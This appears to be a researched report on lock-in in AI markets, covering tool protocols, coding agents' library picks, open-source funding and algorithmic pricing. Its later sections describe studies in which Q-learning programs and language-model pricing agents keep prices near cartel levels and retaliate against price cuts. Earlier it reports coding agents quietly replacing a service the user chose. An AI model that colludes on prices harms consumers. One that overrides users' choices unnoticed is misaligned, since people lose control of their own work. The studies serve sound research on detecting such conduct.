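A model becomes more useful when it can read a company's files, search its database or send an email. At first, developers had to write a separate connection for each combination of AI application and tool, so connecting 5 applications to 20 tools took 100 connections. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common set of rules for how applications and tools describe what they can do and exchange requests. Each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, so the same example takes 25 implementations instead of 100.

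OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025. A company whose tools support it can change models without rebuilding all its connections, so the protocol weakens lock-in to a supplier as an adapter does in Arthur's model. Taboga counts the configuration of these connections, including their passwords and access rules, among the remaining obstacles to switching.

The protocol also has increasing returns. Each new tool that supports it makes it more attractive to application makers, and each new application makes it more attractive to toolmakers. If a better design appeared, a company that adopted it alone would lose access to everyone else's tools, much as a railway that changed its gauge alone would have lost its neighbours' traffic. The protocol that makes suppliers interchangeable could therefore become locked in itself.

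This lock-in would probably be milder than the railways'. An old protocol and a new one can run side by side on the same computer, and programmers can write software to translate between them. No single supplier has the kind of stake in the protocol that Google has in being the default search engine, because Anthropic gave it to a body within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, in December 2025. Like QWERTY, the protocol could persist without anyone defending it.

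Marketplaces for models may concentrate as well. OpenRouter becomes more useful to developers as it adds models, and more useful to sellers as it adds developers. Demirer and colleagues know of no similar service with much business from large companies. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, which customers can avoid by connecting to a supplier directly, and this limits how much it could charge.

### Memory, workflows and chips

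Suppliers could still lock in customers through the history an assistant builds up with each of them. An assistant that has worked with someone for two years may know their projects, their family and how they like a letter to sound. Taboga notes that this history doesn't move easily from one company to another. Unlike a network effect, it ties each person separately, so persuading friends to switch together would not help. Users also want long-term memory, which came second to image and video generation when Awan and colleagues asked what feature they most wished for.

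Switching models can also be costly for businesses. A company that uses AI agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out multi-step tasks) has to decide what the agents may access, write their instructions, and build tests for their work. Much of that effort goes into adjusting to one model's behavior. A rival model may score higher on public benchmarks and still fail the company's tests because it formats its answers differently or asks for permission at different points. The cost of switching grows with the number of tasks the company hands over to agents, even if the price per token keeps falling.

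Agents are becoming a large part of the market. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the growth in token use to them. A chatbot user can switch to another chatbot tomorrow, but replacing the model inside a running process means testing the process again. So the easy switching found in surveys of chatbot users may not carry over to agents.

The oldest candidate for lock-in is the chips and software that AI models run on. Most AI developers train and run their models on Nvidia chips, and in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a software platform for programming them. Developers have written and tuned a great deal of code for CUDA because so many people have Nvidia chips, and buyers choose Nvidia partly because that code runs on them. Windows benefited from the same kind of feedback loop. A rival chip has to be fast and cheap enough to justify the work of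 moving the software to it and finding the errors this introduces.

The largest buyers can afford to rewrite their software for different chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic named Amazon its main training partner in an arrangement that includes Amazon's own chips. For a company that spends billions on computing, even a small saving per chip can pay for the rewriting, while a university laboratory with a few dozen chips would never recover the cost. Many developers now work in PyTorch, a programming framework that hides much of the difference between chips, although the fastest code still tends to depend on the hardware.

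According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, but demand for all AI computing was rising fast. Nvidia's sales therefore do not show how locked in its customers are. A better test would be whether they stayed when a rival offered the same performance for less.

Nvidia gains when models are cheap and plentiful, whoever makes them, because customers need chips to run them. It gives away its own Nemotron models, in some cases along with the training data and methods. Taboga draws a parallel with open-source software, where companies that controlled infrastructure or customer relationships profited as related software became free. Competition among models could continue for years while strengthening Nvidia's position in chips.

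## Coding agents and the software they choose

AI models also choose products for their users, most visibly in software. A coding agent uses a language model to write a program, run it and fix the errors. It needs a programming language and usually some libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or checking passwords. Many libraries are open source, so anyone may use and change them for free, and their authors publish them as packages in public registries. When a developer asks an agent to add a database without naming one, the agent chooses one.

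Buyers in Arthur's model choose between products that improve as more people adopt them. A coding agent depends on earlier adoption more directly, because its model learned from code that earlier adopters wrote. This suggests a loop in which popular languages and libraries appear more often in the training data, so models use them better and suggest them more often. Developers accept the suggestions and write more code with those tools, and companies train the next models on that code.

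Researchers have measured how well models write different programming languages and which tools they pick, and have counted some of the code agents produce. The claim that this code influences which tools the next model picks is still an assumption.

Even if every step holds, the loop increases the leader's share only if agents choose it at a rate above its existing share. Suppose library A appears in 60% of existing code and library B in 40%. Agents write half of all new code, and people write the rest in the proportions that existed at the start of each doubling of the total. If agents also pick A 60% of the time, its share stays at 60%. If they always pick the leader, A gets 80% of new code at first, and its share of all code reaches 70% after the total doubles and 77.5% after it doubles again. If they always pick B, perhaps because it is newer, A's share falls to 45% after the first doubling.

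### How well models write each language

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of success to go to those who already have it. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in programming languages in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*. They asked five models to solve 3,011 puzzles from LeetCode, a practice site that marks answers automatically, in each of nine languages. The table shows, for each language, how often the best model, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded on its first attempt and how many projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, have more than 100 stars (user bookmarks).

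| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% |

Models do very badly in rare languages, and often their code won't run. About 94% of the Erlang programs from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed to compile. But Go has about a quarter as many of these projects as Python and scores only three points lower. Beyond some amount, more code seems to add little, so the loop may have a ceiling, as in Arthur's model. Better models also need less training code. Qwen3-Turbo, the weakest of the five overall, solved 37% of the puzzles in Python and 2% in Rust, while DeepSeek-V3's Rust score was within nine points of its Python score.

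The puzzles probably overstate the handicap for agents, which can read an error message and try again. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues asked coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot to build 17 applications with six combinations of frameworks (libraries that also set a program's overall structure). The experimenter helped only by pasting error messages back in. Popular combinations usually worked within three attempts, but the least popular often needed more than five or never worked.

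Gu and colleagues call this extra effort a productivity tax on less popular technology. They didn't follow developers to see whether it changed what they used, and they say that nobody has yet separated AI's effect from the advantages popular tools already had. A developer may well accept a few more rounds of correction to get a faster program.

### Which tools models pick

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks that named no library, in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. Pandas, a data library from 2010, appeared in answers to 58% of the tasks. Polars, a similar library from 2020 that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast, never appeared. For up to 45% of the tasks where models used the numerical library NumPy, the reference solution did not use it.

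The models also started five projects, such as a trading platform, that were better suited to faster languages than to Python. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs, and no model used Rust. But when researchers asked which language was best for each project, the models' top recommendation matched the language they mostly used in only 7 of the 40 pairs.

Some of this narrowness comes from the test. The prompt told models to use an outside library, which encourages them to use libraries they don't need, although other wordings gave similar results. Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries, which Twist and colleagues consider surprisingly few, but the reference solutions used only 34.

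Popularity does not fully explain the preferences either. Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code would contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produced. Twist and colleagues suspect that AI companies favour Python when they assemble training data or fine-tune their models. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's Azure appeared in only 2% of the cloud-hosting code that seven models wrote, although it had 23% of the cloud market. Amazon, with 32% of the market, appeared in more than 30%.

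*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) later tested an actual agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. It used 2,430 open-ended prompts that named no tool, such as "how do i deploy this?", across four starter projects and three models. Among the answers with a clear main pick, GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, took 94% of its category, Stripe took 91% for payments, and shadcn/ui took 90% for interface components. Redux, a well-established library for managing data in web applications, got none of the 88 picks in its category.

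Ong and Vikati published the study through Amplifying, a company that sells related services and so gains if toolmakers worry about what agents pick. Claude Code extracted the picks from its own answers, and the figures for Stripe and shadcn/ui rest on about 70 answers each. The study didn't compare the agent's picks with those of human developers, and plenty of developers with a project on GitHub would choose GitHub Actions too. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether a tool was picked because it was good or because it was common in the training data. Frequency alone can't easily explain why Redux was never picked, since a model that copied past adoption would have picked it sometimes.

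### Signs that the range isn't narrowing

In 12 of the 20 categories, Claude Code often wrote its own code instead of using a product. It did so in 69% of answers about feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off) and in every answer about logins for the Python project. Across all categories, 252 of 2,073 picks were home-made, more than for any single product. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these by hand and judged that about 80% were really home-made. When an agent writes its own login system, no login product gains a user, so the feedback loop doesn't strengthen any product, though many projects may end up with much the same home-made code.

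Agents that work on established projects use a wide range of libraries. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents had proposed to popular GitHub projects. The agents used 3,988 outside packages. But only 1.3% of the changes added a package that the project didn't already rely on, so new libraries had few chances to be adopted, and much of the variety probably reflects choices that people had made earlier.

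People who use AI also seem to try more libraries. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed to GitHub by the end of 2024. Comparing each programmer's work over time, they linked that level of use to 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations. The comparison can't prove that AI was the cause, and it ends before coding agents spread.

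Coding agents have since spread quickly. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), close to 30% of GitHub projects had adopted them by early 2026, as had 76% of new projects. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that adoption wasn't especially concentrated in the most popular languages.

New packages have multiplied as well. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) compares growth between ChatGPT's release and February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, with growth afterwards. Annual growth in the number of new packages rose from 1% to 23% on Python's registry and from 19% to 123% on Rust's. If agents were steering everyone towards the most popular language, we would expect Python to have gained more than Rust.

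This evidence is weaker than it looks. Python's 23% is below the 26% of the years before ChatGPT. Malo and colleagues warn that spam, changes in registry rules or an influx of new developers could explain part of the rise, and the timing of the acceleration differed between registries. A new package may also have no users, so many new packages could coexist with a few entrenched favourites.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, used GitHub records from 2015 to 2025 to examine whether success had become more concentrated among package contributors. They measured success by how many other packages came to depend on a contributor's work. Some contributors do consistently better throughout their careers, whether through skill, reputation or position. This advantage should have grown if AI mostly helped people who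 were already ahead, and shrunk if AI evened out skills.

The advantage grew after ChatGPT's release, but by about as much as it had grown for an earlier group as their careers lengthened. Subtracting that effect left a change of +0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.23). This is not a detectable break, but the interval includes sizeable shifts in either direction. The records also stop in September 2025, only months after coding agents appeared.

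### Libraries that people use but no longer visit

Some open-source developers make a living because people visit their documentation, ask questions and then buy a paid version or hire them. In "vibe coding", a person describes the program they want and lets AI write it, so an agent can use a library without that person ever seeing its documentation. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models the economic effects of this change.

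In the model, a developer pays to write a package before knowing how good it will be. Once its quality is clear, the developer decides whether to publish it. Publishing costs more money, for documentation and upkeep. Users then pick a package and either work with it directly or leave it to an agent. Only direct users bring the developer any reward.

Suppose publishing costs $1,000 and each direct user is worth $1 to the developer. A package with 1,500 users is worth publishing. If 40% of them switch to agents, 900 direct users remain and publishing no longer pays. Agents also make the package easier to use, which may attract more people, but with 40% of users on agents, the developer would need 1,667 users in total to break even.

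Users lose when packages disappear, because each person has less chance of finding one that fits. In the model, a user's expected benefit is

q × u × m^(1/σ),

where q is the average quality of published packages, u is how much people get out of a package of given quality, m is the number of packages, and σ is how easily one package can replace another. AI raises u. If σ is 3 and half the packages vanish, the benefit falls by 21% even if average quality holds up, so AI would have to raise u by 26% just to make up the loss.

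Koren and colleagues conclude that when maintainers earn only from direct users, more vibe coding reduces the number and quality of open-source packages and leaves users worse off, despite the gain in productivity. This happens only if people switch to agents so readily as the agents improve that maintainers' income falls faster than the cost of writing software. If only professional developers use agents and final users still deal with packages directly, the model predicts more packages of higher quality.

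Different payment arrangements could also prevent the decline, but with plausible numbers the reward per user has to stay very close to today's level, because cheaper development makes up for only a small loss of income. Large companies accounted for 69% of the open-source services market in 2022, and projects funded by their contracts may be less exposed than those that depend on passing visitors.

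Tailwind, a popular tool for styling web pages, fits the pattern. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported in 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80%. In Ong and Vikati's test, Claude Code also chose Tailwind more often than any other styling tool, with 68% of picks. This is one company's experience, and its revenue may have fallen for other reasons too.

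The rise in new packages doesn't settle whether the model is right, because the model describes open source in the long run, and established projects could lose their maintainers even as new ones appear. Agents could then keep choosing a library by default after the work that made it good had stopped. In most markets with increasing returns, more users bring more money for improvement, but in this case they wouldn't.

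### What changes an agent's picks

A coding agent's software choices can change for all its users as soon as its maker releases a new model, whereas a typist who gave up QWERTY needed about a hundred hours of practice. In Ong and Vikati's test, the oldest of three models picked Prisma, a tool for working with databases, in 79% of answers for one JavaScript project. The next picked it in 40%, and the newest never did. Drizzle, a newer rival, rose from 21% to 60% to 100%. Celery, long a standard way to run background jobs in Python, fell from 100% to zero.

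Each of these percentages is based on at most 15 answers, and the models differed in more than age. But all three ran in the same version of Claude Code, so the change came from the models. It also went against the simple loop, which should have strengthened Prisma. A new model mainly affects new projects, though, because code that already relies on Prisma keeps using it until somebody rewrites it.

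Developers can also write instructions for an agent in a file that it reads before each task. Malo and colleagues found about two million such files on GitHub under the two most common names. Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, point out that no controlled experiment has tested whether these instructions override a model's preferences, and they set out a plan for one.

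Related evidence suggests that clear instructions prevent most unwanted substitutions, but not all. Zhang and colleagues gave models code that already used a particular online service and asked for some other change, such as fixing a bug. The models replaced the service with another in about 30% of answers, on a set of prompts chosen partly because they caused trouble. Telling the models to use the original service cut that to about 10%.

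Documentation may matter less than toolmakers hope. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent build programs with 51 frameworks. Between 28% and 40% of the programs actually used the framework, depending on whether the agent could read the documentation, the source code or neither. With neither, the figure was 33%. The frameworks were all fairly popular, so the model may already have known many of them. Documentation could make more difference for a library that appeared after training.

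Models sometimes replaced a service that the user had chosen, but this looks like a side effect of rewriting code rather than a defence of the services they prefer. It happened in only 2% of answers across all the prompts, mostly when the task required a rewrite, such as translating the code into another language. When the task was to add a test, it happened in 0.3%. If the models were defending their favourites, the replacements would steer users back to them. Instead, the replacements were varied, and their distribution didn't match the services that the models preferred when they started from scratch.

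An agent's preference for a tool is easier to change than a typist's habit, because no user has to relearn anything. But an AI company can change that preference for all its users with a single release, which nobody could do with typists' habits. A developer can still name a tool or, as the market for models shows, try another supplier. The company has the most influence over people who leave the choice to the agent and don't check it. In a small study by Zhang and colleagues, 87% of participants didn't notice that a model had swapped one service for another.

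AI companies are also starting to buy the tools their agents choose between. OpenAI bought Statsig, which provides feature flags, and in December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs. In Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex picked Statsig in 27% of answers about feature flags, while Claude Code never did. Claude Code picked Bun in 63% of answers about running JavaScript, and Codex picked it in 13%.

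Amplifying cautions that these gaps are correlations, and that differences in training data or documentation could produce them. The Bun figures rest on only 30 answers from each agent, and Claude may have favoured Bun before Anthropic owned it. Running the same prompts on Claude models from before and after the purchase would help settle this. A jump in Bun's share between them, with no similar change in other companies' models, would be good evidence that ownership had influenced the picks.

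## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Nobody can rerun the search market without Google's contracts, so the evidence on the effect of its payments is indirect. Simulated markets in which programs set the prices are easier to test, because a researcher can stop the simulation, force one seller to cut its price and see how its rival responds. Economists did this in 2020 and concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Two groups repeated the test in October 2026 and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about the same kind of program.

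### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make. Shoppers lean towards the cheaper product but don't all switch to it, and some buy nothing if both cost too much. Out of every 1,000 shoppers, the number who buy from the first seller is

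1,000 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1),

where A₁ is e^(8 − 4 × the first seller's price) and A₂ is the same expression with the second seller's price.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price of about 1.47, also called the Nash price, neither seller can earn more in that period by changing its price alone, and each earns 223 per 1,000 shoppers. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, the sellers' combined profit is highest, and each earns 337 per 1,000 shoppers.

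At the monopoly price, each seller can gain briefly by undercutting the other. If one drops to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, the first earns 412, a one-time gain of about 75, and the second earns 200. But if both then charge 1.47 for even one period, each earns 114 less than at the monopoly price, so a seller that cares enough about the next period does better not to cut. Economists use the word collusion only for high prices that rest on a threat of this kind. Without one, prices could be high simply because the sellers have missed a chance to earn more.

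To show how far prices have risen, researchers use an index,

(price − 1.47) / (1.93 − 1.47),

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues apply the same formula to profits, which gives a higher figure, because profit rises steeply at first and hardly at all near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.775, the price index is about 0.67 and the profit index about 0.87.

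### How the programs learn

Each seller is a Q-learning program, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. It can charge any of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations in which it may have to choose. The table has a row for each situation and a column for each price, and each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates the entry it has just used:

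new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The 0.95 means a profit next period counts for 95% as much as the same profit now. The programs start by picking prices at random and do so less often over time. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, a program still picked its price at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% of the time after a million. A run ended when both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

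The programs did not know the demand formula, could not send each other messages and were not told to cooperate. They still captured 85% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning settings. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues also tested conditions in which threats of punishment could not work. When future profits counted for only 35% as much as current ones, the programs gained 16% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, close to the 12% that the coarse price grid can produce by itself. Programs with no memory, which could not react to a price cut, also gained little. These results suggest that the high prices depended on some form of punishment.

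### The forced price cut

Once the programs had settled, Calvano and colleagues made one of them cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then went back to following their tables.

When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price in the next period, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, the other cut its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. The program that had cut first lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

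Calvano and colleagues considered whether prices were simply returning to their earlier level. They rejected this explanation because, after a small forced cut, both prices fell below the level of that cut in the next period before recovering. This pattern fits a price war, since prices that were simply returning should not fall further first. The rival's cuts were also deeper in the learning settings where profits were higher.

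One of their findings also fits the marble comparison. In 92% of the runs, prices returned to the same outcome from all 225 possible situations, which they took to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption.

### A larger audit of the same programs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. They then switched learning off, so each program only followed its finished table, and ran further tests on all of them.

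The original result held up. The average price index was 0.668, equivalent to a price of about 1.775. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, it raised profit by 35 per 1,000 shoppers in the period of the cut and reduced it by 208 afterwards.

Next they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps the rival by leaving it more customers. The rival reacted much as it had to a price cut, lowering its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 of the pairs before prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin had already reported price wars after price rises in the same market.

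With learning off, two fixed tables determine each period's prices from the last period's, so prices must eventually repeat. For every pair of algorithms, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the path from each of the 225 possible combinations of starting prices. In 914 pairs, about nine in ten, all of the pair's paths led to the same outcome, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance.

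Even without training, when the algorithms' tables held random numbers, prices returned after a forced cut in 70% of trials, taking 14 periods on average. With trained pairs, prices returned in 99% of trials and took 5 periods on average. Training also raised the price they returned to.

Prices also fell when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs. The price index dropped from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a fall in price from about 1.78 to about 1.53. It fell just as far when the two programs had previously settled on the same price with their original partners. So the pattern of responses around that price, which each pair had developed together, did not transfer to new partners.

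In another test, the opponent was a simple script that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price permanently. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut it within four periods, and the high price never returned. A program that had learned that undercutting generally leads to punishment should not have undercut the script.

In the original experiment, a seller that cheats by cutting its price goes back to its own table one period later. That table usually sets a low price too, so part of the seller's loss comes from its own pricing. In the most important test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead calculated, for each program, the sequence of prices that would earn the most against its partner's fixed table. Following that sequence would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by as much as 94%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning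 the most they could.

The paper concludes that the high prices return without anyone enforcing them, and that "collusion survives because deviation is never tried". The rival's response makes a single clumsy price cut unprofitable, but not a well-planned series of cuts. The programs never discover such a series because they have stopped experimenting, and most entries for unusual situations in their tables are based on only a few tries.

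Two further results support this explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishing rules by hand and fitted them into tables of the same size, so the programs had room for a real punishment strategy but did not learn one. When the researchers gave the programs more prices to choose from but no more training, the same experience was spread over more situations, and the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

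### How strong the case against punishment is

Some of these tests cannot rule out enforcement, because a rule that punishes price cuts can also return to one price from any starting point and respond to price rises with a price war. Suppose both programs followed one rule: charge 1.93 if last period both charged 1.93 or both charged 1.47, and otherwise charge 1.47. From any starting point, both would be back at 1.93 within two periods. A rise above 1.93 would set off a price war, just as a cut would. The rule still punishes cuts, because a cut gains about 75 and then loses 114 in the next period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishing rule need not treat rises and cuts differently.

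The argument from small cuts is no better as evidence that the algorithms punish price cuts. A table can send prices anywhere on the grid before they come back, so very low prices along the way need not be a punishment.

The decisive evidence is therefore whether the best plan for cheating is profitable. There was nearly always a profitable plan for cheating against the programs' actual tables, whereas there would be none against the rule just described.

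The two papers conflict on this point. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their runs both programs were already playing a best response to each other, and that a smart opponent would have little room to exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that calculation checked only whether changing one price and then returning to the table would help, and the description in the 2020 paper fits that reading. Training could also explain the difference, because the later programs stopped after two million periods whether or not they had settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked this by training five pairs under the original stopping rule. The best plan still gained 10.4% on average, but five pairs are too few to establish the size of the gap.

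Punishment could also have mattered during training. While the programs were still experimenting, a program that cut its price met a lower price from its rival and recorded a disappointing result, which would have made it less likely to cut again. That would explain why high prices mostly disappeared when Calvano and colleagues removed memory or patience. The later tests froze the tables first, so they show what keeps prices high after training but are weaker evidence of how prices rose.

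Tests with frozen tables don't show what would happen if the programs kept learning. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs with new partners and let them continue learning, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than before. Programs can thus learn to charge high prices again with new partners, although each is designed only to increase its own profit, not to restore the old price.

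### Agents that punish and agents that are only deterred

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested the same question on Q-learning programs and language models. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared what followed with the original. Both versions used the same random draws, so any difference came from the cut. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the cut in full, which is a response of 1 per unit of the cut.

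Even without punishment, a seller that maximises its current profit will lower its price by about 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit of a rival's price cut, because its old price has become too high. Tran and Yu therefore call a response enforcement only if it is larger than that and the initial cut is unprofitable.

They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against three opponents, using reinforcement learning that made it more likely to choose profitable prices. Then they paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind, alongside Q-learning programs and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which they tested without extra training.

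| Seller | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit | Rival's response per unit of a price cut | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 86% | 1.30 | Punishes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 10% | 0.00 | Fixed rule |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 96% | 0.00 | Deterred |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often cheats | 96% | 1.00 | Punishes in 4 of 9 runs |
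| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 27% | 1.01 | Punishes |

The model trained against itself learned to charge its cost plus 0.50. It ignored what the other seller did, and it still added 0.50 after Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten.

The two models that earned 96% of the gap both charged twice their cost in nearly every period, so an observer couldn't distinguish them by price or profit. One had trained against a rival that copied its last price, and had learned that undercutting was unprofitable. But it had never needed to respond to a price cut, so when two copies of it competed, neither would retaliate, and either could gain by cutting its price by 10%.

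The other model had trained against a rival that usually charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. The model learned to copy those cuts because doing so was immediately profitable. When two copies met, each fully matched the other's cuts, which punished them even though neither copy had learned to deter anyone. The punishment was weak. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, cuts of 10% roughly broke even, and cuts of 20% lost money.

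A price war, with prices well below the competitive level, would have stopped the rival from cheating for ten periods and would have paid for itself, but none of these models discovered this. Each of the nine trained models tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut, too seldom to learn the tactic. Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war. The model learned the tactic in all four runs, but in three of them it used the tactic only in conditions like those where it had been forced to. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to use price wars in 49 of 50 runs, with about 30 times as much experience.

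Among nine language models that set prices without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts by Tran and Yu's standard, and it reached cartel-like prices in 2 of 8 sessions. Most of the others followed habits that had little to do with their rival. Changing the currency unit, for instance, moved their prices to a different point between the competitive and monopoly levels, which should not happen if they were responding to the market. The models' notes did not reliably predict their behavior either, since several mentioned price wars but only GPT-5.2 acted on the idea.

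### One kind of program, two verdicts

Tran and Yu treat Q-learning programs in the pricing market as known to punish price cuts, and use them to check that their test works. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the same programs have no punishment mechanism. Yet both papers find that the rival answers a one-period price cut with a large cut of its own, and that the first cut usually loses money.

Tran and Yu count any response as enforcement if it is large enough to make a short deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produces it, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that no deviation be profitable. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their test covers only one-period deviations, so it could miss a strategy that punishes only long or large ones. The test also does not cover the most profitable way to deviate, which they did not calculate for the pairs in the pricing market.

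The rival gives up current profit by cutting its price by 1.3 per unit, when a cut of 0.3 to 0.4 would earn it the most that period. Such a sacrifice is one sign of a defended outcome. But once training is over, it has no effect on the other seller, whose table is fixed and would have brought its price back anyway. The high price is then better described as self-maintaining than as defended, and the apparent retaliation is part of how prices return to that level.

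The test also cannot easily show whether the programs respond specifically to departures from the usual prices or to any disturbance. They store only the last two prices, so any disturbance they can detect is such a departure. Telling the two apart would require programs that also tracked costs or demand.

Q-learning programs can reach cartel-like results even when they don't respond to a trader that deviates. In a simulated financial market, Tran and Yu found that the programs traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, but a trader that deviated gained and the others did not react. The caution came from a flaw in learning, in which random noise made some bold trades look bad early on and the programs stopped trying them.

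### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Q-learning is so slow that its practical importance is uncertain. At one typical setting in the 2020 experiment, programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half even if they change prices every minute. A company could train them in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one partner is of little immediate use with another. Language models don't have this problem because they can set prices from the first day.

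Fish and co-authors tested this with GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that each model saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and kept written plans from one period to the next. Its prompt instructed it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. In 300 periods, pairs of models reached prices well above the competitive level.

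The wording of the prompt had a large effect on prices. One version told the model to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. Another encouraged it to explore and mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but much higher with the first. The models already had the information that lower prices sell more, so the extra sentence probably changed which considerations influenced their pricing.

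Fish and co-authors offered two kinds of evidence that fear of retaliation was involved. When they rewound some runs and inserted a written worry about price wars into a model's plans, the model then charged more. Each model's price also tended to follow its rival's price from the previous period. The first result shows that worrying about a price war raises prices, but not that any seller would start one. The second is weaker, because prices also move together when sellers care only about current profit. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model they had told to consider only the current period.

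The effect also varies by model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra found that 76% of runs ended above the competitive price under the first prompt and 29% under the second, and that hardly any reached the monopoly price.

Prices also depend on how a company connects the model to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Most standard learning programs end up pricing close to cost there. Language models that chose a price every period from a full record of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. When the models instead received a summary of their own results every 25 periods and assigned probabilities to different prices, two such sellers moved towards the competitive price.

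### Sellers that differ from each other

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same program. Real competitors have different software, data and goals, and economic theory gives reasons to expect these differences to make high prices harder to sustain.

Take the threat to charge the competitive price for ever after a cut. It deters a seller only if the weight that seller puts on next period's profit is at least

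(412 − 337) / (412 − 223) ≈ 0.4,

where 412 is the profit from cutting, 337 the profit from holding the monopoly price and 223 the competitive profit. A seller with a weight of 0.2 will cut whatever the other threatens, so a patient seller has no reason to hold its price up for such a partner.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted some sellers to be patient and others to be short-sighted, and measured how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

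| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program with learning off | 2% |
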